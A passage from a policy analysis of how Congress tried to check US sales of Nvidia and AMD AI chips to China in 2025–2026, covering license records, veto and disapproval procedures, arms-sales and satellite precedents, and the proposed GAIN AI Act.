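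BIS imposed the restriction through "is informed" letters, which are private notices that require a particular company to get a license, as the law firm HSF Kramer explains in *Chipmakers confirm new US export licensing approach consistent with US-China framework agreement*. Officials cited the supercomputer risk, and no public evidence connects their decision to the letters from Congress.

Nvidia was lobbying against restrictions on the H20. Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, in early April, and NPR reported on April 9 that the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the chip. Nvidia says the government notified it of the restriction that same day. Huang's access to the president did not prevent the restriction in April, though it may have helped Nvidia in July.

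Huang met Trump the week before the administration reversed the decision in July (Hawkins, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*). Washington had also been lifting other export controls, including those on chip design software, in return for Chinese sales of rare-earth minerals. Throughout the trade talks, Trump's team had insisted that the H20 was not up for discussion, so Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's later admission that it had been a bargaining tool is stronger evidence than the timing alone that the talks influenced the reversal. The admission explains the original restriction less well, since officials may have imposed the control for security reasons and later used it in the talks.

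Some officials gave The Wire China a different explanation in *Walling Off China* (2025). They thought the deals with Nvidia and AMD were not part of any strategy, because the administration had gutted the National Security Council and other bodies that used to drive export control policy, leaving decisions to the president's whim. If they are right, whoever spoke to Trump last may have mattered more than Congress or the trade negotiators.

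Moolenaar objected to the reversal in another letter in July, without success. He and his colleagues had much the same arguments and powers as in January. The letters of early 2025 may have helped officials who already wanted to restrict the H20, but the lawmakers could not make the administration keep the restriction once the president wanted something else.

### The H200: objections and approvals

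Congress had more warning over the H200, and more of its members objected. Even so, the approvals went ahead.

Within days of Trump's December 2025 announcement, Moolenaar wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask for a briefing by January 15 (Roy, 2025, *Nvidia H200 Chip Decision Subject of House China Panel Inquiry*). In the letter, he disputed that Huawei was about to catch up (House Select Committee on China, 2025). He argued that Huawei's planned 910D chip was a step backward from its 910C, because controls on factory equipment and advanced memory had kept Chinese manufacturers from producing the better design at scale. Meeks and Warren then demanded the license files on December 22.

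BIS issued the rule that made the sales possible on January 13, one day after Meeks and Warren's deadline and two days before Moolenaar's. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House hearing the next day that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernization, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). The White House's top technology adviser defended the sales in testimony the same day.

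Most Republicans at first avoided criticizing the president publicly, though unease grew in private, Axios reported on January 9 in *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). Rep. Brian Mast of Florida, the chairman of House Foreign Affairs, had defended the decision in December. He told reporters that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had explained the administration's strategy to him one-on-one, according to Fox News' *Trump's green light for Nvidia sales to China sparks alarm*. The clearest documented influence at this stage was therefore Kessler's on Mast.

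On January 21, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2, with one member voting present, for Chairman Mast's bill to restrict chip exports, as Roll Call reported in *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security still began approving licenses the next month, and by May it had cleared roughly ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chip.

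The administration may have added some of the conditions in the January rule to calm Congress. But no published document attributes any of them to a lawmaker, and the administration had its own reasons to want them.

The evidence of company influence is more direct and includes US officials' account of Huang's phone call to Trump before the December announcement. In January, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026), Teter told more than a dozen officials writing the export terms that he had met with Trump and Huang, and said, "He wants this to go fast." This evidence shows that the company could speak to the people drafting the terms while Meeks and Warren were still asking for the files, but it does not prove that Nvidia decided any particular term.

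### What the released license records contain

Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14, 2026 that Commerce had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status, Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. On November 19, the committee published records covering December 2025 to May 11, 2026. It called them the most detailed public disclosure in ECRA's history in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

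The committee had published licensing data once before, in 2021, with totals for the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC. Rep. Michael McCaul, then its senior Republican, welcomed the "concrete statistics" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Brings Transparency to Tech Transferred to Blacklisted Chinese Companies*. This time the public could see the names of individual buyers.

Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million H200 and MI325X chips to Chinese customers. BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about 26 percent, across 21 applications. News reports on the records give these figures for the best-known buyers:

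| Buyer | Chips approved | On the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 | Since January 2025 |
| ByteDance and a subsidiary | about 150,000 | None reported |
| DiDi | 99,780 | None reported |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | Since June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | Since June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | Since June 2026 |

The ByteDance and DiDi figures combine Nvidia and AMD approvals described in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026). These orders were marked "not shipped" in the records, and none of the other approved chips had shipped by May 11 either.

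The four companies on the Pentagon's list account for 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of the total. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former US official, found that share "astonishing" and doubted that Commerce had done a serious security review. The listing does not itself ban exports, and only Tencent was on the list when BIS approved the sales. The Pentagon added the other three in February, quickly withdrew the change and listed them again in June, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (2026).

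The later date is a weak defense because the Pentagon had reached its conclusion well before the approvals. On October 7, 2025, Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg told the heads of the armed services committees that Alibaba, Baidu and BYD belonged on the list, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Pentagon Cited Alibaba on China Military Aid in Oct. 7 Memo* (2025).

In total, the approvals fell far short of what the companies requested, but this does not seem to be a concession to Congress. Alibaba received 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it sought, while Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they asked for. The Decoder had reported in May, in *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*, that each buyer could purchase up to 75,000. Tencent received 150,000, split evenly between Nvidia and AMD, so the limit probably applied to each supplier separately.

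Applicants rated the risk of diversion, meaning that the chips would end up with a forbidden user, as "low" in every application. Nvidia's applications named several companies that would install the equipment, including Maginfra and Beijing New Matrix, which Mast called "fake companies". *New York Times* reporters found the listed offices of both empty. Mast raised BIS approval of sales through them only as a possibility.

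Nvidia also applied on April 6 to sell 40,800 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service in Hong Kong. The *Times* and the research company Strider Technologies traced Lettall to an owner that also controls a supplier of parts for Chinese missiles, according to RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026). Nvidia says it never shipped an H200 to Lettall and will not. It says the approvals in general are subject to "strict conditions and limited volumes". Commerce says it reviewed the applications case by case under the January rule.

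Congress had little to do with the lack of shipments by May. Lutnick blamed Beijing, which was holding back purchases to protect Chinese chipmakers. Deliveries rose once Beijing granted import licenses, even though American lawmakers were still objecting, which fits his explanation. In July BIS approved more buyers, including a unit of the telecoms company ZTE, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Fear of Congress may have contributed to Nvidia's later halt to shipments, but the committee's publication of the records cannot have caused it, because the halt came first.

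### The tighter controls of November 2026

Commerce tightened its controls twice in November, when pressure from Congress was strongest. On November 12, Senate leaders of both parties backed an investigation of Nvidia, and Mast asked Kessler to testify. On November 16, Commerce issued an interim rule on Chinese companies that rent restricted chips in foreign data centers. On November 23, it added the Singapore company Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian firms to the Entity List.

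This is a better case for congressional influence than the H200 licenses, because the administration moved in the direction lawmakers wanted. Mast and Rep. Rick Crawford, the Arkansas Republican who chairs House Intelligence, had complained about remote access as early as April. But the administration faced other pressures at the same time. *The New York Times* had reported that US intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive close to Huang to be a Chinese asset. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and both parties were considering chip restrictions for the annual defense bill. Officials had probably begun writing the rule before the November letters, since four days is very little time to write a technical rule. The letters may have sped up its release, but no official has said so.

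In July, Meeks criticized Commerce for adding no Chinese companies to the Entity List since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade. This complaint is easier to check because it is specific. Commerce added seven companies in November, all based in Southeast Asia.

The documented results of congressional pressure in these episodes are mostly disclosures of the number of H200s sold, the list of applications and the names of the buyers. Lawmakers may also have influenced the H20 restriction and the November measures, but the only evidence so far is that their demands came before both.

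### What Democrats gain in January 2027

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the new House to the Republicans' 173, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They will control committees, so they can choose hearing topics and issue subpoenas without Republican support. Senate leader Chuck Schumer has promised to investigate both Nvidia and the administration, and House Democrats have begun to examine whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions.

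Meeks and Warren already have the right to request license files, but Democrats will gain the committee votes to publish them. They could release the records of approvals after May 11, including the ZTE unit's, even if every Republican on the committee objects. They could also subpoena Nvidia's messages with the White House and compare them with the dates of the decisions, which would be much better evidence of company influence than anything now public.

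Congress will still find it harder to enforce subpoenas against federal officials than against companies, so investigators may learn more from Nvidia than from the Commerce Department. The Justice Department will still decide whether to prosecute contempt, and the president can claim executive privilege over advice he received. A statute lets the Senate enforce its subpoenas in civil court, but it exempts federal officials who refuse on the government's behalf.

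The Senate majority will also be able to reject nominees, a far stronger power than a hold. It cannot reject Kessler or Lutnick, who are already in office. During Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, Warren argued that Congress should set AI export policy by legislation rather than leave it to talks among the administration, China and technology executives (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). If she becomes chair of Senate Banking, she can put such a bill to a committee vote, but it would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

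## How far can a statute bind the president on exports?

A statute, unlike a letter or a hearing, can require the Commerce Department to refuse a sale, but few export statutes do. Most require officials to report a decision or to wait before carrying it out, and leave the decision to the president.

### From a report to a flat ban

The table lists the main statutory controls, starting with the one that leaves the president the most discretion.

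| Control | What officials must do | What the president can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Give Congress information, usually after a decision | Approve any sale |
| Notice and waiting period | Tell Congress about a planned sale and wait a set number of days | Approve the sale when the time is up |
| Certification | State formally that the sale meets a condition in the statute | Approve the sale if the responsible official will sign |
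| Joint resolution of disapproval | Wait while Congress decides whether to block the sale | Veto the resolution and go ahead |
| Fixed technical limit | Refuse chips above a performance figure in the statute | Approve chips below the figure |
| Flat ban | Refuse all sales of a product to a named country | Nothing, unless the statute allows a waiver |

The value of a certification depends on who has to sign it and whether anyone can check it. In 1998 Congress required the president to certify, at least 15 days before any export of missile technology to China, that the export would not measurably improve Chinese missiles or space rockets. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to certify that a sale to an adversary does not reduce the supply of chips for American customers, according to *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), an endorsement by the advocacy group FDD Action.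 A president can dismiss a department head who refuses to sign, but a congressional committee that doubts a signed certification still has a specific statement to investigate.

An export ban that the president can waive may do little more than require the president to explain an export. After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Congress barred exports of American satellites for launch on Chinese rockets. But it let the president waive the ban by reporting that a launch was in the national interest, and Presidents George H. W. Bush and Clinton did so many times.

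Congress can also bar sales unless it consents to them. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that has not become law, nobody could export an advanced AI chip to China unless Commerce approved the sale and Congress then enacted a joint resolution approving it. Either chamber could block a sale by not acting. But Congress would have to pass a law for every sale it wanted to allow, and BIS had approved 21 applications for H200 and MI325X chips by May 2026.

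Even a flat ban works only if the executive branch enforces it. In April 2024 Congress passed a law forbidding app stores to distribute TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it and kept extending the order until investors completed a deal a year later. Members of Congress generally cannot sue a president for failing to enforce a law, and ECRA's limits on judicial review would make a suit over chip licenses even harder.

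Exporters would have their own reasons to obey a chip ban. The government has five years to bring a case under ECRA, longer than a presidential term, so a company that ignores the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule today could in principle face a case under the next president. The law firm Pillsbury pointed to this risk in its advice on the rule.

### Why a committee cannot veto a license

The Supreme Court's ruling in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case, prevents Congress from letting a committee vote down a single sale, which would be the simplest way to stop one.

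Jagdish Chadha, a Kenyan-born student with a British passport, stayed in the United States after his visa ran out. In 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation. The immigration statute let either chamber of Congress reverse such a decision by its own vote, and in December 1975 the House reversed the suspensions granted to Chadha and five others.

The Court struck down that part of the statute by 7 votes to 2. It reasoned that the House had changed the legal rights of a person outside Congress, which is what legislation does. The Constitution requires both chambers to pass the same text of legislation and present it to the president, who can sign or veto it. The Constitution itself lists the few exceptions, such as the Senate's vote on a treaty, and the House's action was not among them. Two weeks later the Court affirmed lower-court rulings against similar clauses, one of which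 had required a vote of both chambers. The House and Senate therefore cannot cancel a license by voting together either, unless they also present the measure to the president.

If Congress amended ECRA to let the House Foreign Affairs Committee revoke Nvidia's license to sell H200s to Alibaba, the committee's vote to revoke it would be unconstitutional for the same reasons as the House's vote on Chadha. It would take away Nvidia's legal right to export without any action by the Senate or the president.

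Justice Byron White, in dissent, counted nearly 200 statutory provisions that the decision threatened. He thought Congress needed them because it had given agencies so much power, and that without the provisions it would have to write impossibly detailed laws or give up control. ECRA is a good example of this problem because it grants broad power with few limits.

After the decision, Congress can still require officials to report a planned action and wait before taking it, which gives lawmakers time to pass a law. It can also make a delegated power expire, so that a president has to ask Congress to renew it. Congress gave up that option for export controls in 2018, when it enacted ECRA without an expiry date.

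### How many votes an override takes

A joint resolution of disapproval goes to the president like any bill. A president who has just approved a sale will presumably veto a resolution against it, and Congress can override the veto only by a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which is 290 of 435 in the House and 67 of 100 in the Senate if every member votes.

By Lau and colleagues' count of the new Congress, an override with every Democrat in favor will still need:

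- House: 290 − 259 = 31 Republicans, or 18 percent of the 173
- Senate: 67 − 56 = 11 Republicans, or 25 percent of the 44

The House count leaves out three seats. If Democrats hold all three, they will need 28 Republicans. Absences also lower the threshold, because only members who vote count under the Constitution.

It is hard to say whether those Republican votes exist. By January 2026, Rep. Brian Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act had 16 Republican sponsors, including Mast, according to Roll Call. That is about half the number an override would need, and some of them may not be in the next Congress. The committee's 42–2 vote for the bill is limited evidence of support for an override, because members risk less by advancing a bill than by overriding a president of their own party. Congress overrode only one of the ten vetoes of Trump's first term, his December 2020 veto of the annual defense bill.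 The House voted 322 to 87 to override it, and the Senate voted 81 to 13. Members had many reasons to save that bill, few of which would apply to a resolution about one shipment of chips.

Senate voting rules favor whichever side benefits from inaction. Under a disapproval procedure, a president who wants to allow exports needs only 34 senators to sustain a veto of the resolution. Once a ban is law, the president has to get it repealed, and 41 senators can normally prevent that by filibuster.

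### The arms sales model

Mast has compared his bill with the controls on foreign arms sales. The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 requires the executive to notify Congress of major sales and gives lawmakers a chance to block them. Its history is the best guide to how a similar procedure might work for chips.

In 1974 Congress gave itself power to block large arms sales by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass but the president does not sign. Only one of these resolutions reached a floor vote in both chambers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2024). In 1981 the House voted 301 to 111 against President Reagan's plan to sell Saudi Arabia radar surveillance planes and other equipment, but the Senate rejected the resolution 48 to 52, three votes short of stopping the sale. In 1986, after *Chadha*, Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint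 one, which the president can veto. To override a veto, opponents of a similar sale would now need 67 Senate votes, 19 more than they got in 1981.

The formal notice period for arms sales is 30 days for most countries and 15 days for NATO members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand (Kerr 2024, *Arms Sales*). Congress can also pass an ordinary law to block or change a sale at any time before delivery. A similar law on chip exports could have stopped all of the roughly 880,000 chips that BIS had approved by May 11, 2026, because none had shipped.

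Most of the bargaining happens before the formal notice. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, described a confidential stage, usually lasting 20 to 40 days, in which committee staff can ask for classified briefings and raise objections. If the chair or ranking member of a responsible committee places a hold on a sale, the State Department generally does not send the formal notice until it has resolved the concern. This process lets Congress examine sales without voting on each one. The executive tolerates it because it avoids public fights that could embarrass a foreign partner, and because Congress might otherwise write stricter laws.

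No statute makes a committee hold on an arms sale binding. In February 2025 the Trump administration sent formal notice of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite a committee hold, and the only remedy under the Arms Export Control Act was a resolution of disapproval. A law that made holds binding would probably conflict with *INS v. Chadha*, the 1983 Supreme Court decision that struck down the legislative veto.

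The Congressional Research Service counted 298 resolutions of disapproval up to December 2024, of which 171 were concurrent and 127 joint. None blocked a sale. Congress came closest with a 1985 law on arms for Jordan, which led Reagan to postpone a major sale until at least early 1986.

This record understates Congress's influence, because an administration that expects a fight can change or drop a sale before sending notice, and nobody has a full count of those cases. But Congress has this influence only when the administration wants to avoid a fight. Khawam doubts that the same informal stage before notice would develop for chips, since the AI OVERWATCH Act is meant to constrain an administration that opposes its purpose. Without that stage, he warns, lawmakers would have to judge complicated sales within the formal notice period or object without knowing enough about them.

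The 2019 dispute over arms for the Gulf states shows what happens when a president is willing to fight Congress. Sen. Robert Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat, had been holding up sales of guided bombs to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates since 2018. In May 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared an emergency over Iran, which let the administration skip the act's review period, and approved 22 transactions worth about $8 billion for those two countries and Jordan. In June the Senate passed resolutions against all 22, with a few Republicans joining the Democrats. The House took up and passed three of them in July.

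Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override him, even though opponents had won majorities in both chambers. One override vote was 45 to 40, short of the 57 votes needed for two-thirds of the 85 senators voting. The emergency clause had also removed the waiting period, so the administration could proceed while Congress was still debating. Lawmakers of both parties threatened to abolish the clause, according to Khawam, but it remains in the act.

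### Satellites and ZTE

Congress has had more success by changing the export rules themselves. In 1996 the Clinton administration moved the licensing of commercial communications satellites from the State Department, which regulates them as munitions, to the generally more permissive Commerce Department. Around that time, engineers from the American companies Loral and Hughes were helping China investigate failed launches of American-made satellites. This became a scandal in 1998, when reports suggested that their advice might have improved Chinese missiles.

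In October 1998, Congress used the annual defense bill to return satellites to the State Department's munitions list. Clinton objected to the change but signed the bill, and it took effect in March 1999. He could not easily avoid the change, because Congress had taken the decision away from the Commerce Department rather than only asking for notice.

The change proved hard to undo even after its drawbacks became clear. The munitions rules applied to exports to allies as well as to China, and to many minor parts. European manufacturers began to advertise satellites with no controlled American components, which they could sell without US approval. In 2012 the Defense and State departments concluded that most commercial satellites could safely return to Commerce Department control. In a defense act signed in January 2013, Congress restored the president's power to move them, and Commerce took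 over most of them in 2014, about 15 years after losing them. Congress kept a ban on satellite exports to China, with a waiver that requires notice to lawmakers.

Supporters and opponents of a chip ban can both use this precedent. It shows that Congress can reverse a president's decision to loosen controls, and also that an outdated restriction can last for years. But much of the damage to American satellite makers came from limits on sales to friendly countries, whereas the main chip bills would ban sales only to adversaries.

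The attempt to restore penalties on ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, failed. ZTE had pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American equipment to Iran. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about punishing the employees responsible, and barred it from buying American goods for seven years. ZTE depended on American chips and soon stopped its main operations. Trump then announced that he was working with Xi Jinping to get the company back into business, and in June Commerce agreed to lift the ban in return for a $1 billion fine, another $400 million in escrow and new management.

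Senators of both parties added a provision to their defense bill that would have overruled the president and restored the penalties on ZTE. The Senate passed the bill 85 to 10, but the White House lobbied against the provision, and the House bill had no equivalent. Negotiators for the two chambers dropped the provision in July, keeping only limits on the US government's use of ZTE and Huawei equipment. The final act also contained ECRA, which delegated export controls to the president with no expiry date.

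The 1998 satellite provision and the 2018 ZTE provision both concerned China, were attached to annual defense bills and were opposed by the president, but only the satellite provision became law. Republicans controlled Congress both times, and the president was a Democrat in 1998 and a Republican in 2018. Party is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the satellite provision changed a general rule, whereas the ZTE provision would have canceled a settlement that the president had personally discussed with China's leader.

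### Could Congress undo a rule that loosens controls?

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a faster way to cancel an agency's rule. Before a rule can take effect, the agency must send it to both chambers and to the Comptroller General, who heads GAO. Congress then has 60 days, not counting long recesses, to use special procedures against it. In the Senate, 30 members can force a resolution canceling the rule out of committee, and opponents cannot filibuster the resolution. If it becomes law, the rule has no effect and the agency may not reissue it in "substantially the same form", as Pillsbury explained.

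Congress can use the act against a BIS rule that loosens controls, and Sen. Elizabeth Warren has tried. BIS had extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, but in November 2025 it suspended the extension for a year. The U.S. Senate's *S. J. Res. 112* (2026), proposed by Warren and ten other Democrats, would cancel the suspension. Senators forced the resolution out of the Banking Committee by petition on April 30, 2026. According to the advocacy site Modern Action, it was still waiting for a floor vote in July, with the suspension due to end in November.

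BIS can also loosen controls without publishing a rule, as it did when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. Warren asked GAO whether the press release announcing that decision counted as a rule. Commerce argued that it was only a first step toward repeal. GAO disagreed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), because officials had already told staff to stop enforcing the Diffusion Rule against anyone. It found that the planned repeal was not yet final, but that the nonenforcement policy was a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress.

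Warren had the GAO opinion printed in the Congressional Record that month. The Senate has treated such an opinion as enough to open the fast procedure, even years after the original decision. In October 2025 it voted to disapprove a 2022 decision on oil land in Alaska after GAO classified it as a rule, according to the Congressional Record (2025). If Congress disapproved BIS's blanket policy of not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS would lose that policy, but Congress would still have trouble making officials bring cases.

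The act has three weaknesses as a check on chip sales. First, it does not cover rules "of particular applicability", which GAO defines as rules addressed to a named party and based on that party's circumstances. This almost certainly excludes a license for Nvidia to sell H200s to Tencent, and probably excludes a private letter telling one company that it needs a license or no longer needs one.

Canceling a rule also may not stop the exports it allows. If Congress had disapproved the January 2026 H200 rule, BIS would have returned to a presumption of denial for those chips, but the president could have continued the sales by formally treating them as exceptions.

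The president can also veto the resolution. Nearly every successful use of the act has followed a change of president, when the new one wanted to repeal a predecessor's rules. The procedure still lets the minority party force a vote. In April 2026 Senate Democrats used it against a rule on work permits and lost 47 to 50, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Blocks Bid to Revive Automatic Work Permit Extensions* (2026). From January, Democrats will have the votes to pass such resolutions in both chambers. They will also get a new 60-day period for rules that BIS issued in the last months of 2026. They may be too late for the H200 rule if BIS sent it to Congress when it was issued.

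Lawmakers can use the same act to fight tighter controls. In 2024 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 24 to 23 for a resolution to overturn a BIS rule restricting firearms exports, according to The Lobby News' *H.J.Res. 164*, but the full House never voted on it.

### Does such a law invade the president's powers?

Opponents of the AI OVERWATCH Act object that it would interfere with the president's conduct of foreign affairs. David Sacks, then at the White House, shared a post claiming that the bill "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China", and added, "Correct." That objection concerns policy, while the constitutional one rests on Article II, which makes the president commander in chief and gives him the power to make treaties and receive ambassadors. On this view, a president negotiating with Beijing must be free to offer or withhold chips,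 and Congress cannot take that choice away.

Defenders of presidential power often cite *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), in which the Supreme Court called the president the "sole organ" of the nation in international relations. The case was about a ban on exporting weapons to Bolivia and Paraguay. But President Franklin Roosevelt had imposed that ban under a resolution of Congress, so the Court did not have to decide whether he could have acted against one.

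The argument that Congress can bind the president rests on the Foreign Commerce Clause in Article I, which gives Congress the power that it delegated in ECRA and can take back. In 1904 the Supreme Court upheld a law that kept low-quality tea out of the country, holding that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. In the steel seizure case of 1952, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidential power is at its lowest when a president acts against the will of Congress. A president who licensed a chip that Congress had banned would be in that position.

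A president can still win such a dispute if the Constitution gives the power to him alone. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Court struck down a law that let Americans born in Jerusalem list Israel as their birthplace on their passports, because only the president can recognize foreign governments. The same majority declined to give the president unlimited control of foreign affairs. Licensing a commercial export to Tencent is much closer to regulating foreign trade, which Article I assigns to Congress, than to recognizing a country.

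Khawam also relied on past practice. Congress has banned munitions exports to state sponsors of terrorism, subject to a waiver, and it moved satellites in 1998 over Clinton's objection. Courts have never struck down the arms sales procedure in its present form. That is weaker evidence than the text of Article I, because Congress has never used the procedure to block a sale, so nobody has had a reason to challenge it in court.

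The White House has also objected to statutory limits outside foreign affairs. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2025) raised "significant policy and constitutional concerns" about that year's Senate defense bill. One provision would have barred changes to certain military radio frequencies unless the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff both certified them. The White House objected that this would hinder the president's executive authority, according to Breaking Defense's *White House comes out against Senate FY26 NDAA language on DoD spectrum* (2025). The administration might make a similar objection to a chip bill that required several officials to agree before a sale.

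Congress has the stronger case on a ban or a waiting period for chip exports. Its case would be weaker if it tried to give a committee the final decision or dictate what the president says to a foreign government.

### Fixed limits or adaptable procedures

A statute that limits chips by performance can quickly become outdated, as an earlier limit on computers did. In 1997 Congress required exporters to notify Commerce before selling a computer capable of more than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second to China or dozens of other countries. The president could raise the limit, but only after reporting to Congress and waiting 180 days. By 1999 Apple's new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, exceeded it. Congress cut the waiting period to 60 days in 2000.

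A fixed limit can also miss chips that lawmakers would want to cover, as BIS's own limits missed the H20. BIS restricted that chip by letter. If the limits had been in a statute that also took away BIS's power to add to them, closing the gap would have required another act of Congress. Lawmakers can avoid that problem by letting BIS tighten the statutory limit but not loosen it.

Khawam argued for a review procedure rather than a permanent ban. He said Congress would write a ban to fit one assessment of the threat, and inertia could keep it in force after the reasons for it had gone. The arms sales law has lasted for 50 years partly because it sets out how to decide and leaves the outcome open. He suggested a similar review for even the most powerful chips, with informal holds and no emergency waiver, so that a president could quietly withdraw a sale that Congress opposed. But he accepted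 that this would work only if the executive regards congressional oversight as legitimate.

The 2019 vetoes give strong reason to doubt that a review procedure would stop a determined president. If lawmakers mainly want to keep the best chips out of China whoever is president, they need a ban, and the satellite case suggests that it should be narrow and easy to revise. An expiry date is one way to force a revision. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the version of the AI OVERWATCH Act cleared for the defense bill in December 2026 would block sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months. If the period began that month and Congress did not extend it, the ban could end in mid-2028, while Trump was still in office.

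## What did the first bills against chip sales to China propose?

The GAIN AI Act would have let a chipmaker sell to China only after it had met demand from American buyers. The SAFE Chips Act and the RESTRICT Act would have ordered the Commerce Department to refuse all sales of chips above a certain level. Lawmakers proposed all three between September and December 2025, and none had become law by December 4, 2026.

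### Which sales the GAIN AI Act covered

Sen. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Sen. Elizabeth Warren proposed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act on September 2, 2025, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The Senate included a version of the amendment in the defense bill it passed in October, but negotiators left it out of the final bill. Sponsors also introduced it that fall as two standalone bills, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), which differ only in details.

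Both bills covered chips and computers that BIS lists under 3A090 or 4A090, and anything "functionally equivalent or substantially similar". They also set their own numerical limits, including a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second. That limit covered Nvidia's H20, which falls just short of the bills' TPP and density thresholds but has a bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes per second. The bills exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as most gaming cards.

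The countries of concern were those under a US arms embargo or on BIS's lists of embargoed countries and sponsors of terrorism, plus Hong Kong and Macau. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) puts the total at about two dozen. A company with its headquarters or parent in one of these countries counted as a restricted buyer wherever it operated, so a Chinese firm could not avoid the rules by taking delivery in Malaysia.

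The September amendment, printed as the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (Congressional Record, 2025), was broader. It would have required a license to send advanced chips anywhere except to three BIS country groups made up largely of allies and partners. It also declared that Commerce should deny licenses for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The sponsors had dropped both provisions by November, which left the bill with no position on whether any chip was too powerful for China to have.

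### What an exporter had to certify

To apply for a license, a chipmaker had to certify four things:

- It had given American buyers a right of first refusal on the chips.
- It had no backlog of American orders for the same chip or a comparable one.
- It could not reasonably foresee that the sale would cause such a backlog, or reduce production capacity for American buyers, in the following 12 months.
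- It was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms than American ones.

Commerce had to deny any application without the certification. It could also deny an application that included one, since neither bill promised approval.

The right of first refusal would begin with a public notice that the chips were for sale. Under the Senate bill, American buyers would then have at least 15 business days to respond. A buyer that asked for some or all of the chips would come ahead of the Chinese customer if it took "material steps" to complete the purchase within another 15 business days. The process could add about six weeks to a sale. If several American buyers wanted the same chips, the chipmaker would choose among them, because the bill barred officials from doing so.

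The Senate bill did not require the chipmaker to publish the customer's name, the price or the delivery schedule. It also did not specify what price an American buyer would have to pay. The House bill settled this by requiring the buyer to accept the terms on offer.

### An example with two customers

Suppose Nvidia can deliver 10,000 H200s next quarter. An American cloud company has ordered 10,000, and a Chinese company offers to pay 20 percent more for the same number. If Nvidia sold to the Chinese company, it could not fill the American order on time. Because of that backlog, Nvidia could not truthfully certify the sale, and Commerce would have to deny the license regardless of the higher price.

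If the American company had not yet ordered anything, it could still respond to the public notice. If it requested and bought 6,000 chips, Nvidia could then apply to sell the other 4,000 to China, as long as no other American customer was waiting.

A backlog of American orders for Blackwell chips could also have blocked H200 sales to China, even if no American buyer wanted an H200. The Senate bill counted a backlog of any comparable product that used a "substantially similar" production process or supply, and TSMC makes the two chips on closely related production lines.

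But the definition of a backlog had a weakness, because an order counted only if the chipmaker could not fill it within "commercially standard" lead times. *Letter to Congress Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supported the bill, noted that in late 2024 Nvidia's Blackwell chips were sold out for about the next 12 months. If regulators accepted a year's wait as standard, an order that had been waiting 11 months would not count as part of a backlog. A worse or longer shortage would make it easier for a chipmaker to argue that such waits were standard.

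### The exemption for trusted American companies

The bills also offered American cloud companies something. A "trusted United States person" could send covered chips to its own data centers in any country that was not a country of concern, such as the United Arab Emirates, without the usual license. To qualify, a company had to:

- protect the chips against theft and diversion
- keep at least half of its total computing power in the United States
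- have no more than 10 percent ownership from countries of concern
- submit to yearly audits or attestations

The Senate bill added a preference for chips from factories that support American manufacturing.

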